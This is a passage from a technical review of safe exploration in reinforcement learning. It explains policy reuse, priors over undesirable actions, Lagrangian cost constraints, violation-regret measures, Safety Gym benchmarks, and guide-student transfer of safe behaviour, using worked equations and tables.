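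In another test, the robot learned 50 tasks in sequence and built its own library of policies. It stored a new policy only if none of the old ones had been very useful in learning it. With a lenient threshold for usefulness, it stored about 14 policies, roughly one per room. Its average gain was above 0.2 for most thresholds, compared with about 0.12 for learners that started each task from scratch.

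Similarity also matters beyond this grid. *Combining Trained Models in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods that reuse trained models, identifies similarity between source and target as the clearest recurring condition for reuse to help.

### What a collision costs in this score

A robot that drives into a wall on this grid loses one step and nothing else. The Q-values show how small a mistake that is. Suppose the robot is n steps from the goal, and ignore the random error in its movements. If it takes the best action and continues along the shortest route, it receives its reward of 1 on the nth step, discounted n − 1 times. If it hits a wall, it is still n steps away but has used up a step. If it moves one cell in the wrong direction, it is n + 1 steps away and has also used up a step. So

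$$Q(\text{best step})=\gamma^{\,n-1}\qquad Q(\text{collision})=\gamma\cdot\gamma^{\,n-1}=\gamma^{\,n}\qquad Q(\text{wrong way})=\gamma\cdot\gamma^{\,n}=\gamma^{\,n+1}$$

With γ at 0.95, a collision lowers the value by 5% and a step in the wrong direction lowers it by 9.75% (1 − 0.95²), so the agent learns to rate a collision as the smaller mistake. The calculation leaves out any damage a collision might cause.

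The average gain also can't be used to tell collisions from other delays. Ten collisions make the robot ten steps late, and so do five steps in the wrong direction, because the robot has to retrace them.

Fernández and Veloso's score does count exploration, because they average over every learning episode, including the random moves. An agent that only moves at random scores almost 0. But the score is the same whether a random move only wastes time or breaks something.

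Policy reuse may well have reduced collisions. The walls are the same in every task, and a policy that is optimal for its own destination never hits them, because that would waste a step. So for the first part of each episode, the robot follows a policy that avoids walls, at a time when a robot learning from scratch would still be moving more or less at random. But each long episode still contains about ten random moves, and early in training the new policy is hardly better than random. Finding out which effect is larger would require counting the collisions.

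### The charge against transfer methods

Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, did count them. They criticise policy reuse and its relatives for pursuing quicker learning "without consideration to the cost of executing poor exploratory actions during learning". Besides policy reuse, the transfer work they cite includes:

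- source-policy selection, in which the agent works out during training which old policy is the best one to reuse;
- kickstarting, in which a trained teacher's policy guides a new agent early in training and then fades out;
- successor features, which store what the agent can expect to encounter separately from what it is worth, so that the agent can quickly re-evaluate old behaviour when the rewards change.

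For policy reuse, the charge is right about collisions but too strong about wasted time, which the average gain does record.

Karimpanal and colleagues then reran the grid with different rewards. Reaching the goal still earns 1, but a collision now earns −1 and every other step −0.1. They also raised the limit on an episode from 100 steps to 500. The new rewards reverse the order of the two mistakes, as the Q-values for a robot 20 steps from the goal show:

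| Action | Original rewards | With −1 per collision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best step | 0.377 | −0.87 |
| Step in the wrong direction | 0.341 | −0.98 |
| Collision | 0.358 | −1.82 |

A step in the wrong direction is now 0.11 worse than the best step, and a collision is 0.96 worse.

### Learning a list of bad moves

Even when collisions are penalised, an agent that starts a new task from scratch has to hit each wall to learn about it. To carry that knowledge over from earlier tasks, Karimpanal and colleagues give the agent a prior before it starts the target task. The prior is a set of moves that were bad in all the earlier tasks. If driving north from a certain cell was a mistake whatever the destination, there is probably a wall north of that cell. The method needs the Q-values of several source tasks in the same building and has four steps.

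**Undesirability.** For each source task, the algorithm measures how much worse an action is than the best action in the same state. This gap is the size of the action's advantage:

$$|A_i(s,a)|=\max_{a'}Q_i(s,a')-Q_i(s,a)$$

The first version of the paper uses the gap only for the lowest-rated action in each state and sets it to zero for the others. The final version scales the gap, which makes it easier to compare tasks whose rewards differ in size.

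**Agreement across tasks.** The algorithm averages the gaps over the source tasks and multiplies the average by a factor between 0 and 1, which is high when the tasks agree. The factor is a normalised entropy. Let w_i be the gap in task i. Then, for N tasks,

$$w'_i=\frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}\qquad H=-\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_{i}w'_i\ln w'_i$$

Suppose there are four source tasks. An action with a gap of 1 in each has an average gap of 1 and a factor of 1, so it scores 1. An action with a gap of 4 in one task and 0 in the other three has the same average but a factor of 0.19, so it scores 0.19. The algorithm marks an action as consistently undesirable if its score exceeds a threshold, which was 0.35 in the grid.

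No gap in the grid is larger than about 1.05 before scaling, so the factor never falls below 0.9 and makes little difference. The result depends mostly on the average, because an action that is bad in only one task out of four already has a low average.

**Pseudo-reward.** For each marked action, the algorithm works backwards from the Q-values to the reward that must have produced them:

$$r_i=Q_i(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')$$

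For the collision in the table above, this gives −1, the original penalty. The algorithm averages these rewards over the source tasks, weighted by w′, and limits the average to an absolute value of 1. All unmarked actions get a pseudo-reward of 0. The agent then runs ordinary Q-learning on the pseudo-rewards, and the resulting Q-values are the prior. It can do this with the same moves it makes while learning another task, so it needs no extra practice.

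**Biased exploration.** When the agent proposes an exploratory action on the target task, it checks the action against the prior with probability ρ, which Karimpanal and colleagues set to 0.95 in the grid. If the prior rates the action as unsafe, the agent draws actions at random until one passes. It skips the check in the remaining 5% of cases so that every action keeps some chance of being tried, which Q-learning needs to converge on the best policy.

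The cliff agent had no such check on its random moves.

However, the algorithm updates the prior for an action only after the agent has carried out that action, so the agent has to hit a wall from a given cell before the prior contains anything about that wall. The agent must also have hit the wall while learning the source tasks, or their Q-values would not reflect the penalty. A collision count that starts with the target task omits the collisions from both stages.

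### How much a prior can help

Karimpanal and colleagues also calculated how much the prior reduces unsafe exploration. The reduction depends on the prior's correctness, C, which is the share of unsafe actions that it marks as unsafe.

Suppose that a state has |A| possible actions, of which U are unsafe. The chance that an epsilon-greedy agent takes an unsafe exploratory action is then

$$p_{\text{greedy}}=\frac{\varepsilon U}{|A|}$$

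An agent with a prior behaves in the same way when it skips the check, which happens with probability 1 − ρ. When it does check, it removes U actions and picks one of the remaining |A| − U. Each truly unsafe action has a probability of 1 − C of still being among them. Altogether,

$$p_{\text{prior}}=\varepsilon\rho\,\frac{U(1-C)}{|A|-U}+\varepsilon(1-\rho)\,\frac{U}{|A|}$$

Dividing the second expression by the first removes ε, and rearranging gives the paper's Theorem 4:

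$$\frac{p_{\text{prior}}}{p_{\text{greedy}}}=1-\frac{\rho\,(|A|\,C-U)}{|A|-U}$$

This ratio is the share of unsafe exploratory actions that remains. For the grid, with four actions, one of them unsafe, and ρ at 0.95:

| Correctness of the prior | Share of unsafe exploratory actions that remains |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 68% |
| 0.25 | 100% |

A perfect prior removes all unsafe exploratory actions except the 5% that occur when the agent skips the check. On the cliff, with ε at 0.1, it would cut the risk of a fall at each edge cell from 2.5% to 0.125%. About six of the 144 falls in 500 episodes would remain, slightly under 5%, because an agent that rarely falls rarely has to cross again. The benefit shrinks quickly as the prior gets worse. A prior that catches half of the unsafe actions removes less than a third of the harm. Each time it misses the unsafe action, it removes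 a harmless one instead, which leaves the agent three actions to choose from rather than four and raises its chance of picking the unsafe one from a quarter to a third.

At a correctness of 0.25, the prior is no better than marking one of the four actions at random, and the two effects cancel out. Below 0.25 the prior does harm, and one that always marks the wrong action leads to 32% more unsafe exploratory actions than no prior.

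The theorem covers only exploratory actions. An agent whose new Q-values are still wrong can also hit a wall by taking the action it rates highest.

### Collisions and returns in three environments

Karimpanal and colleagues tested the prior in the grid of rooms and in two other simulated environments. In Island Navigation, the agent must reach a goal without stepping into water, and it learns with a neural network rather than a table of Q-values. The third environment was a task from Safety Gym, a set of environments for robots with continuous movements. They placed 12 hazards between the robot and its targets.

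| Environment | Source tasks | Trials | Harm with the prior | Return with the prior |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Grid of rooms | 4 | 10 | fewer collisions | higher |
| Island Navigation | 4 | 15 | fewer steps into water | higher |
| Safety Gym, 12 hazards | 3 | 3 | fewer collisions | higher |

In the grid, plain Q-learning and PRQ-learning each had fewer collisions and higher returns with the prior than without it. Most of the gain came early, when exploration is most frequent. The results are plotted as curves without totals, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

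In their discussion, they compare each algorithm only with its own improved version and do not say whether policy reuse alone led to fewer collisions than plain Q-learning. So even with the collisions counted, readers can't tell from the text whether Fernández and Veloso's method made the robot safer or more dangerous.

The Safety Gym result is the weakest of the three. It comes from only three trials, and another algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, collided far less often, although its returns were poor. Karimpanal and colleagues point out that PPO-Lagrangian receives a separate signal for each violation, which their own agent does not. They also reduced the prior's influence by 5% after each episode, so after 50 of the 1,000 training episodes it had fallen to about 8% of its initial strength. Any later effect of the prior must have been indirect, through what the agent had learned in the first few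 dozen episodes.

### When the prior is wrong

The method can only recover a hazard from old Q-values if that hazard lowered the rewards in the source tasks, however many source tasks there are. Under Fernández and Veloso's original rewards, the lowest-rated action in a state is usually a step away from the goal, and collisions are rated higher. The lowest-rated step would also vary between tasks because their goals differ, so a prior built from them would contain few walls or none.

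The method's definition of "unsafe" is also a problem. In the final version, an action is unsafe if its Q-value in the prior is below the average for that state. What the agent avoids therefore depends on the prior, not on any outside standard of harm. Doan et al. (2025) object that this definition nearly always marks some action as unsafe, even in safe states, and so hinders exploration.

The definition works in a small grid with an exact prior. In the middle of a room, all four moves have a value of 0, so none is below average. Next to a wall, the move into the wall has a value of −1 and the other three have a value of 0, so only the collision is below average. But a neural network almost never produces four equal values. If it rates the moves in the middle of the room at 0.02, 0.01, 0 and −0.01, two of them are below the average of 0.005, and the agent avoids both for no reason.

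Karimpanal and colleagues say that such false alarms only slow learning down. A false alarm doesn't cause a collision directly, but slower learning means more episodes, each of which carries some risk. When the prior wrongly marks an action, the check lets that action through only 5% as often as before, so an agent that explores at random will take about 20 times as long to try it. If the builders have removed a wall, the robot may keep taking the long way round for most of its training.

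Builders can also put up new walls, which is more dangerous. Karimpanal and colleagues changed the grid in four ways to test whether the old prior still helped as a starting point for learning a new one. In three layouts they added or removed some obstacles, and the old prior gave a better start than starting from scratch. In the fourth they moved most of the obstacles two cells up and two to the right, and the old prior made the initial errors slightly larger. They conclude that a prior is transferable to some extent but not in general.

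These errors are in the prior's Q-values. The experiment did not measure how often a robot with the outdated prior would hit the new walls, but Theorem 4 gives some idea. After a shift of two cells, the prior marks many moves as dangerous that are now harmless and misses many that now lead into a wall. Its correctness could fall below 0.25 even though most of the building looks the same, and exploration would then be more dangerous than with no prior.

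Letting the agent correct its knowledge of hazards on the new task seems to help. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) tested this with a learned summary of how near the agent is to unsafe states, which it transferred between two Safety Gym tasks. With the summary fixed, the agent got its cost under the limit sooner than an agent that learned the summary from scratch, but its final performance was worse because the hazards were distributed differently in the two tasks. When the agent could keep adjusting the summary, it still met the limit sooner, and its final performance about matched that of the agent that learned from scratch.

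### Policy reuse with a safe teacher

Fernández later adapted policy reuse for safety. In *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2019) replace the old policy with a teacher, a controller that is safe but not very good. In the original method ψ falls with every step, wherever the robot is, but here it depends on how far the current state is from the nearest state the agent remembers. In familiar states the agent mostly follows its own policy, with small random variations. It becomes more likely to follow the teacher as states become less familiar.

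This method assumes that unfamiliar states are risky and that similar states call for similar actions, so it needs neither a list of hazards nor source tasks in which the agent was penalised for them. PI-SRL, an earlier algorithm by García and Fernández, made the same assumptions but consulted the teacher only once the agent had crossed a fixed boundary, when it can be too late to keep a helicopter from crashing.

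García and Fernández compared PI-SRL with the new method on a simulated helicopter that has to hover in the wind, over 5,000 episodes and ten runs. PI-SRL crashed during training. The new method did not crash at three of its four settings, and at the boldest of these three it earned about as much reward as PI-SRL. It did crash at the fourth setting, where the teacher's influence begins almost as abruptly as in PI-SRL. García and Fernández advise engineers to begin with the most cautious setting and stop once the policy is good enough, since searching for a bolder setting can cause a crash.

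Huang and colleagues apply a similar principle to lane changing, but adjust the teacher's influence according to measured cost rather than unfamiliarity. The teacher has more influence on the agent's value estimates while the cost is over its limit, and less as the agent learns to stay within the limit.

Karimpanal and colleagues had raised two objections to PI-SRL, and both apply to its successor. Straight-line distance may be a poor measure of how similar two states are, because two cells on either side of a wall are close together but require different actions. And in many practical settings, nobody has a safe teacher. García and Fernández tested bad teachers. The agent still learned a nearly optimal policy from a teacher that crashed occasionally, though it sometimes crashed while learning. When the teacher crashed constantly, the agent crashed less than the teacher but learned a much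 worse policy.

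## Safety Gym: counting cost over the whole of training

The grid of rooms had no separate signal for collisions, so Karimpanal and colleagues had to change its rewards to make a collision count as worse than a wasted step. In 2019, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments that report reward and cost separately at every step. Researchers still use it and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, to compare methods for safe learning.

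### Robots, tasks and hazards

In each environment, a robot must complete a task in a cluttered area. The simplest robot, Point, moves on a flat plane and has one control for turning and one for driving. Car steers with two separately driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs with three controls each. The task is to reach a series of goal positions, press a series of buttons, or push a box to a series of goals.

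The designer can add five kinds of element for the robot to avoid:

- hazards, which are circles on the ground that the robot can physically enter but should not;
- vases, which are fragile objects that it should not touch or move;
- pillars, which are fixed obstacles;
- buttons other than the one it is supposed to press;
- gremlins, which are moving objects that it has to keep clear of.

Three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty make 18 environments with constraints. The software rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so the robot has to recognise hazards through its sensors rather than memorise their positions.

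The reward depends only on progress in the task. The cost is 1 at any step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 at all other steps. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so its cost is the number of unsafe steps. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25 per episode.

### Three numbers for each training run

Ray and colleagues report the final policy's return, its cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. A dangerous training run raises the cost rate even if the final policy is safe. They count all cost, not just the amount above the limit, because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk.

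Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit is 25, so the average training episode meets the limit if the cost rate is at most 0.025. This is a loose standard, because Point and Car trained for 10 million steps, and a run of that length can include 250,000 unsafe steps and still meet it.

Dividing by the number of steps makes runs of different lengths easier to compare, but Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the average over a very long run can hide a bad start. This is a particular problem for transfer, which is supposed to shorten training. Suppose one robot learns from scratch in 10 million steps with a cost rate of 0.02, and another starts from a transferred policy and needs only 2 million steps, with a cost rate of 0.05. The second robot has the higher cost rate but takes half as many unsafe steps, 100,000 instead of 200,000. A study of transfer therefore needs to report the total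 as well.

### Penalties or constraints

A designer can combine reward and safety into one signal by subtracting a penalty for each unsafe step. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of the benchmark, explains the difficulty of choosing that penalty with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose a reckless car completes ten trips a day with two collisions, and a careful one completes six trips with none. If each trip earns 10 points, the careful car scores higher only if the fine is above 20. If each trip earns 20 points, the fine has to be above 40, although a collision does no more damage than before. With a constraint, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car stays within that rate.

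Ray and colleagues add that a designer cannot calculate the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also conjecture that costs transfer between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product may be little help in learning to assemble another, but a cost for hitting a person applies whatever the robot is building.

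Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, make the case for a single reward. They argue that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward function, so a constraint gives the designer a second difficult job. Instead, they calculate how large a penalty has to be:

$$\bar{R}=\min\left\{R_{\min},\;(R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

Here R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest rewards in the task. D is the largest expected number of steps in an episode under any policy that eventually finishes. C measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of finishing safely, and is 1 when the agent has full control. If rewards range from −0.1 to 1, D is 50 and C is 1, the result is −55. If C is 0.5 instead, the result is −110. Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that with any harsher penalty, the optimal policy minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending, whatever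 the other rewards are. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) contains a similar result for tasks with discounted rewards.

In practice, D and C are unknown, so the agent estimates the penalty from the gap between the lowest and highest values it has encountered. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this on a harder version of Point's goal task, in which entering a hazard ends the episode. Their agent failed far less often than two constrained algorithms with a cost limit of 0, but it earned a lower return.

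However, the method applies only to harm that ends the episode, and it treats all such harm as equally bad. In the standard Safety Gym tasks, the episode continues after an unsafe step. The theorem also describes only the optimal policy. The cliff agent still fell when it explored, even though its penalty was large enough to keep its greedy policy from falling.

The choice between a limit and a penalty depends partly on whether some harm is acceptable. A limit makes sense for wear on a robot's joints, where a little does not matter. For a collision with a person, the designer wants the lowest achievable probability, and a very large penalty represents that goal more directly than a limit of 25.

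### How the Lagrangian method works

The Lagrangian method, the usual way to train an agent under a constraint, is the one from the first section that maximises reward minus λ times cost. The adjustable weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Each round of training has three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm measures the average cost per episode, J.
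2. The algorithm changes the multiplier in proportion to the distance between J and the limit d, but never lets it fall below zero:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J-d)\}$$

3. The algorithm updates the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost.

Here α sets how quickly the multiplier changes. If λ starts at zero, the agent has to break the limit before it receives any penalty.

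The delay also causes trouble later. Suppose that in every round, pursuing reward adds 5 to the cost per episode and the penalty subtracts 5λ, with α set to 0.04. The limit is 25, the cost starts at 35, and λ starts at 0.

| Round | Cost per episode | λ after the update |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 35 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 38 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 26 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 19 | 0 |
| 15 | 33 | 0.5 |

At first the multiplier λ is too small to hold the cost down. In round 6 the cost gets back near the limit, but λ is then at its highest, and the agent becomes much more cautious than necessary. λ then falls to zero, and the cost rises above the limit again.

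Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed this cycle in Safety Gym and explained it using control engineering. The standard multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it responds to past costs rather than the current one. They added one term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing. In the example above, adding 0.1 times the current violation to the penalty is enough to stop the cycle. The cost then falls below the limit in round 7 and stays within one unit of it. The first six rounds are still above the limit, because even the improved penalty responds only once a violation has occurred.

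### Results in 2019 and in 2026

Ray and colleagues tested two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which improve a neural-network policy in small steps and ignore the cost. They also tested a Lagrangian version of each and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update. The results below are relative to PPO and averaged over all 18 environments, with three runs in each. "Final violation" counts only the cost above the limit.

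| Algorithm | Final return | Final violation | Cost rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

The Lagrangian versions nearly eliminated the final violation but still had about a quarter of PPO's cost over the whole of training. Not all of that cost came from early mistakes, because a policy with a cost of exactly 25 per episode has no violation but still adds to the cost rate.

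They also lost most of the return. With the Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a relative return of 0.0, so its low cost is weak evidence about whether a robot can walk to a goal safely.

Ray and colleagues pointed out that when a standard algorithm doesn't store past experience, the agent has to keep having accidents to learn from them. They suggested methods with a memory or a model of the environment. SafeDreamer, which trains partly inside a learned model, later reached nearly zero cost on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

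The Lagrangian method remains common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents PPO-Lagrangian as a standard baseline and warns that it can oscillate. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to remove the oscillation by estimating how the cost is drifting during training and correcting for it. They report up to 74% fewer violations, 89% smaller violations and 67% lower average cost. However, their method starts with the agent's current cost as its target and gradually lowers that target to the limit, so by design it permits violations early in training.

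*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the single multiplier with a neural network that gives each state its own, so the penalty can be high next to a hazard and low in open space. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks, this method met its safety constraints with high returns and did better than several other Lagrangian methods.

These results show progress on the weaknesses of 2019, but they can't be added to the 2019 table because the newer papers use different baseline algorithms. A percentage improvement over a Lagrangian method can't be converted into a score relative to PPO.

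### Violations that cancel out

In the example of the oscillating multiplier, the average cost over the first 14 rounds is just under the limit of 25, yet half of those rounds exceed it. Similarly, episodes that alternately cost 5 and 45 average exactly 25, but every second one exceeds the limit by 20.

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of adding up violations over K episodes of learning:

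$$\text{with cancellation: }\sum_{k=1}^{K}(J_k-d)\qquad\text{without cancellation: }\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\{0,\;J_k-d\}$$

Here J is the expected cost of the policy that the agent uses in episode k. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the agent alternates between a policy that always costs 5 and one that always costs 45. After 10,000 episodes, the total excess cost is 0 if episodes below the limit cancel those above it, and 100,000 if they don't. Later papers call these totals weak and strong regret for the constraint.

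Efroni and colleagues proved bounds for four algorithms that grow with the square root of K. The bounds for the two algorithms that use linear programming hold without cancellation, but they could prove the bounds for the two Lagrangian algorithms only with cancellation, and they left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) attributes the weaker guarantee to oscillation, which stops the individual policies from meeting the limit even approximately.

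*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) showed that the problem also occurs in practice. In small random tasks, the ordinary Lagrangian algorithm kept breaking the constraint throughout the run. Changing its learning rate made the oscillations faster or slower but no smaller. Müller and colleagues damped them by rewarding some randomness in the policy and discouraging large multipliers, and the policy then stabilized.

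They also proved that the total violation without cancellation grows no faster than about K^0.93. This was the first such guarantee for an efficient algorithm that updates the policy and the multiplier together, but it is weak. Halving the guaranteed average violation per episode takes well over 10,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a square-root bound. In their simulations, the algorithm did better than this bound guarantees.

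Much stronger guarantees followed in 2026. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) proved that total violation can stay almost constant however long training lasts. Its algorithm adds a safety margin that starts large and shrinks as the agent learns more about the environment. With a limit of 25, it might first aim for 15 and gradually move towards 25. Zhang and colleagues' method instead starts with a loose target and tightens it. Because of the margin, Zuo, Wang and He's bound on lost reward grows faster than the square root of the number of episodes. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) gives a square-root bound on both lost reward and violations counted without cancellation, for tasks that a fixed number of features can describe.

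None of these results rules out violations altogether, since an agent without prior knowledge can find out that an action is unsafe only by trying it. Müller and colleagues therefore guarantee only that the share of episodes with a violation above any given size shrinks towards zero.

Even the total without cancellation can miss bad episodes, because it uses the expected cost of each policy. A single policy can cost 5 in one random layout and 45 in another. If the two layouts are equally likely, the expected cost is 25 and the total violation is zero, although about half of the episodes break the limit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes a kind of constraint that catches this case by limiting the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold. If at most 10% of episodes may cost more than 25, this policy fails because about half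 of its episodes do.

### Long runs of unsafe steps

Two episodes with the same cost can also differ in how the unsafe steps are spread out. A robot might clip the edge of a hazard 40 times in one episode, for one step each time, and in another drive into the middle of a hazard and stay there for 40 steps. Both episodes have a cost of 40 and the same effect on the cost rate.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* proposes a metric that distinguishes the two episodes, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). It takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, which is 1 in the first and 40 in the second, and averages over episodes. If heat, pressure or radiation builds up during contact, the second episode is probably much more dangerous. A long run also suggests that the robot hasn't learned to return to a safe state, which is useful to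 know before it trains on real hardware.

EMCC can supplement the cost rate but not replace it. A robot that enters and leaves a hazard on alternate steps has 500 unsafe steps in an episode, but its longest unsafe run is one step. EMCC also gives little weight to instant harm. One step of contact may break a vase, while a robot can spend 40 steps at the edge of a hazard without lasting damage.

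## The safe guide: transferring safe behaviour separately from task skill

The Safety Gym agents in the previous section all learned from scratch. With a separate cost signal, researchers can also measure how transfer affects harm. Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots in a hallway full of walls and then moved them to hallways with other obstacles.

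### From walls to poles and people

The robot has to travel from one end of the hallway to the other, using a depth camera to see obstacles. It earns reward for moving forward and receives a cost for touching an obstacle. The walls shift slightly at the start of each episode so that the robot can't memorise their positions. In one target task, poles replace the walls, and the reward and cost functions stay the same. In the other, the walls are replaced by simulated people who follow recordings of real human movement.

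Knight and Achiam trained two Safety Gym robots, the wheelless Point and the four-legged Doggo, with a Lagrangian method. The table compares robots just transferred from the walls environment with robots that had finished training in the new hallway.

| Robot and new obstacles | Return, trained there | Cost, trained there | Return on arrival | Cost on arrival |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Point, poles | 1,090 | 0.4 | 756 | 1,000 |
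| Point, people | 1,040 | 16 | 935 | 5.5 |
| Doggo, poles | 800 | 1.8 | 877 | 3.1 |
| Doggo, people | 965 | 2.2 | 946 | 3.9 |

The transferred Point had a cost of 1,000 per episode among the poles, 2,500 times that of a Point trained there. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the robot probably spent most of its time pressed against poles. Knight and Achiam note that a robot that has never seen a round object can get stuck trying to pass between them. The transferred Point still earned 69% of the return of the Point trained there, so a researcher who looked only at reward would have seen a useful head start.

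The transferred Point had a cost of only 5.5 among people, about a third of the cost of a Point trained there. Judging by how similar the tasks look, transfer to the poles should have been easier, because poles stand still like walls and only their shape is new. People have a new shape and also move unpredictably, and Knight and Achiam call this an extremely difficult transfer problem.

Part of this contrast comes from how contacts were counted. The simulated people can fall on the robot, so the robot receives a cost only the first time it touches each person. Leaning against one person for 900 steps counts once, while leaning against a pole for 900 steps counts 900 times. The costs for poles and people therefore can't be compared with each other, but each can be compared with the cost of a robot trained in the same hallway. By that measure, Point did far worse among poles and better among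 people.

The outcome also depended on the robot. Doggo made the same move from walls to poles, and its cost on arrival was 3.1. Knight and Achiam had given both robots their most recent reward and cost as inputs, and found that a robot with this information learned to step back after touching something. This habit apparently did not get Point out from between the poles. The general similarity of the two tasks could not have predicted this, so an engineer would have to measure the cost on arrival for each robot and each new task.

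The robots then kept learning in their new hallways. Knight and Achiam plot Doggo's total cost from arrival onwards, which they call regret. The transferred Doggo accumulated much less cost than a Doggo that learned there from scratch, and earned comparable returns. Knight and Achiam do not plot this total for Point, so its bad start among the poles may or may not have outweighed the collisions of a Point learning from scratch. The 0.4 in the table doesn't settle this, because it is the cost of a finished policy and leaves out everything the robot hit while learning.

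Knight and Achiam attribute their success mostly to the similarity between the training and target hallways. They leave open how to keep a robot within its cost limit as the tasks become less alike.

### A guide that learns from cost alone

In these experiments, a single policy contained both the robot's caution and its skill at moving down the hallway. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) proposed learning about safety first, separately from any particular task, in settings where mistakes do little harm. The agent could learn in simulation, while moving slowly, with a person present, or from records of past accidents. It would then use what it had learned to avoid unsafe actions while learning new tasks.

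In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), Yang, Simão and colleagues use two policies, a guide and a student. The guide learns in the source task how to move around without causing harm. The student then learns the target task while imitating the guide, which takes over when the student risks causing harm.

The source task has a cost signal but no task reward, because the engineers may not know yet what the robot will have to do. An agent trained only to stay within a cost limit could stand still. Yang and colleagues therefore reward the guide for the distance it covers in each step and for varying its actions, as long as it keeps to the limit. Since the guide's training doesn't depend on the student's goal, engineers can train it once and reuse it for many tasks.

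The student learns with the Lagrangian method, and receives an additional reward for acting as the guide would:

$$r''=r+\beta\,\log \pi_{\text{guide}}(a\mid s)$$

Here r is the target task's reward, and π_guide(a | s) is the probability that the guide would take action a in state s. The weight β is the Lagrange multiplier (λ in the previous section), so imitation counts for more while the student is over its cost limit.

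Suppose that in some state the guide would brake half the time and accelerate 1% of the time. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.7 and −4.6. When β is 2, the student loses 1.4 points for braking and 9.2 for accelerating. When β has fallen to 0.1, it loses 0.07 and 0.46, so the reward of the target task has much more influence.

*Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, states that the guide's influence vanishes once the student is safe, so the student ends up solving the original problem. That holds if the best policy is well within the cost limit, but if it is right at the limit, the multiplier generally settles above zero and some pressure to imitate the guide remains.

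### When the guide takes over

The student takes time to learn to imitate the guide and could do a lot of damage early on. Yang and colleagues therefore also let the guide control the robot. Under their main rule, control-switch, the student starts every episode and acts until a step incurs a cost. The guide then takes over until the episode ends.

The guide is trained to keep its expected cost within the limit from the states it has experienced, including states where something unsafe has already happened. If the student drives into a hazard, the guide should be able to drive out and stay safe afterwards.

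The rule cannot prevent the first unsafe step, because that step is what triggers it. This is acceptable when the limit allows several unsafe steps per episode, but not when a single step can injure someone. (SOOPER, the subject of a later section, has a fallback policy with a formal guarantee.)

They compared control-switch with linear decay, a fixed schedule in which the guide acts most of the time at first and less as training goes on, whether or not the student has become safe.

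Under either rule, the student learns partly from actions that it did not choose. If it treated them as its own, its value estimates could become unstable. Yang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each sample:

$$\text{weight}=\frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{acting}}(a\mid s)}$$

The denominator is the probability of the action under whichever policy was in control. If the guide took an action that it chooses 80% of the time and the student would choose 20% of the time, the sample gets a weight of 0.25. The method keeps all weights between 0.1 and 2, so that no sample has far too little or far too much influence. With control-switch, it also draws three quarters of the training samples from the student's own actions.

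### Safety jump-start and time to safety

Taylor and Stone's jumpstart and time to threshold measure transfer in terms of reward. Yang and colleagues define a counterpart of each for cost:

- **Safety jump-start** is how much closer to the cost limit the agent is in its first episodes than an agent that learns from scratch.
- **Time to safety** is how many fewer interactions it needs before its expected cost is within the limit.

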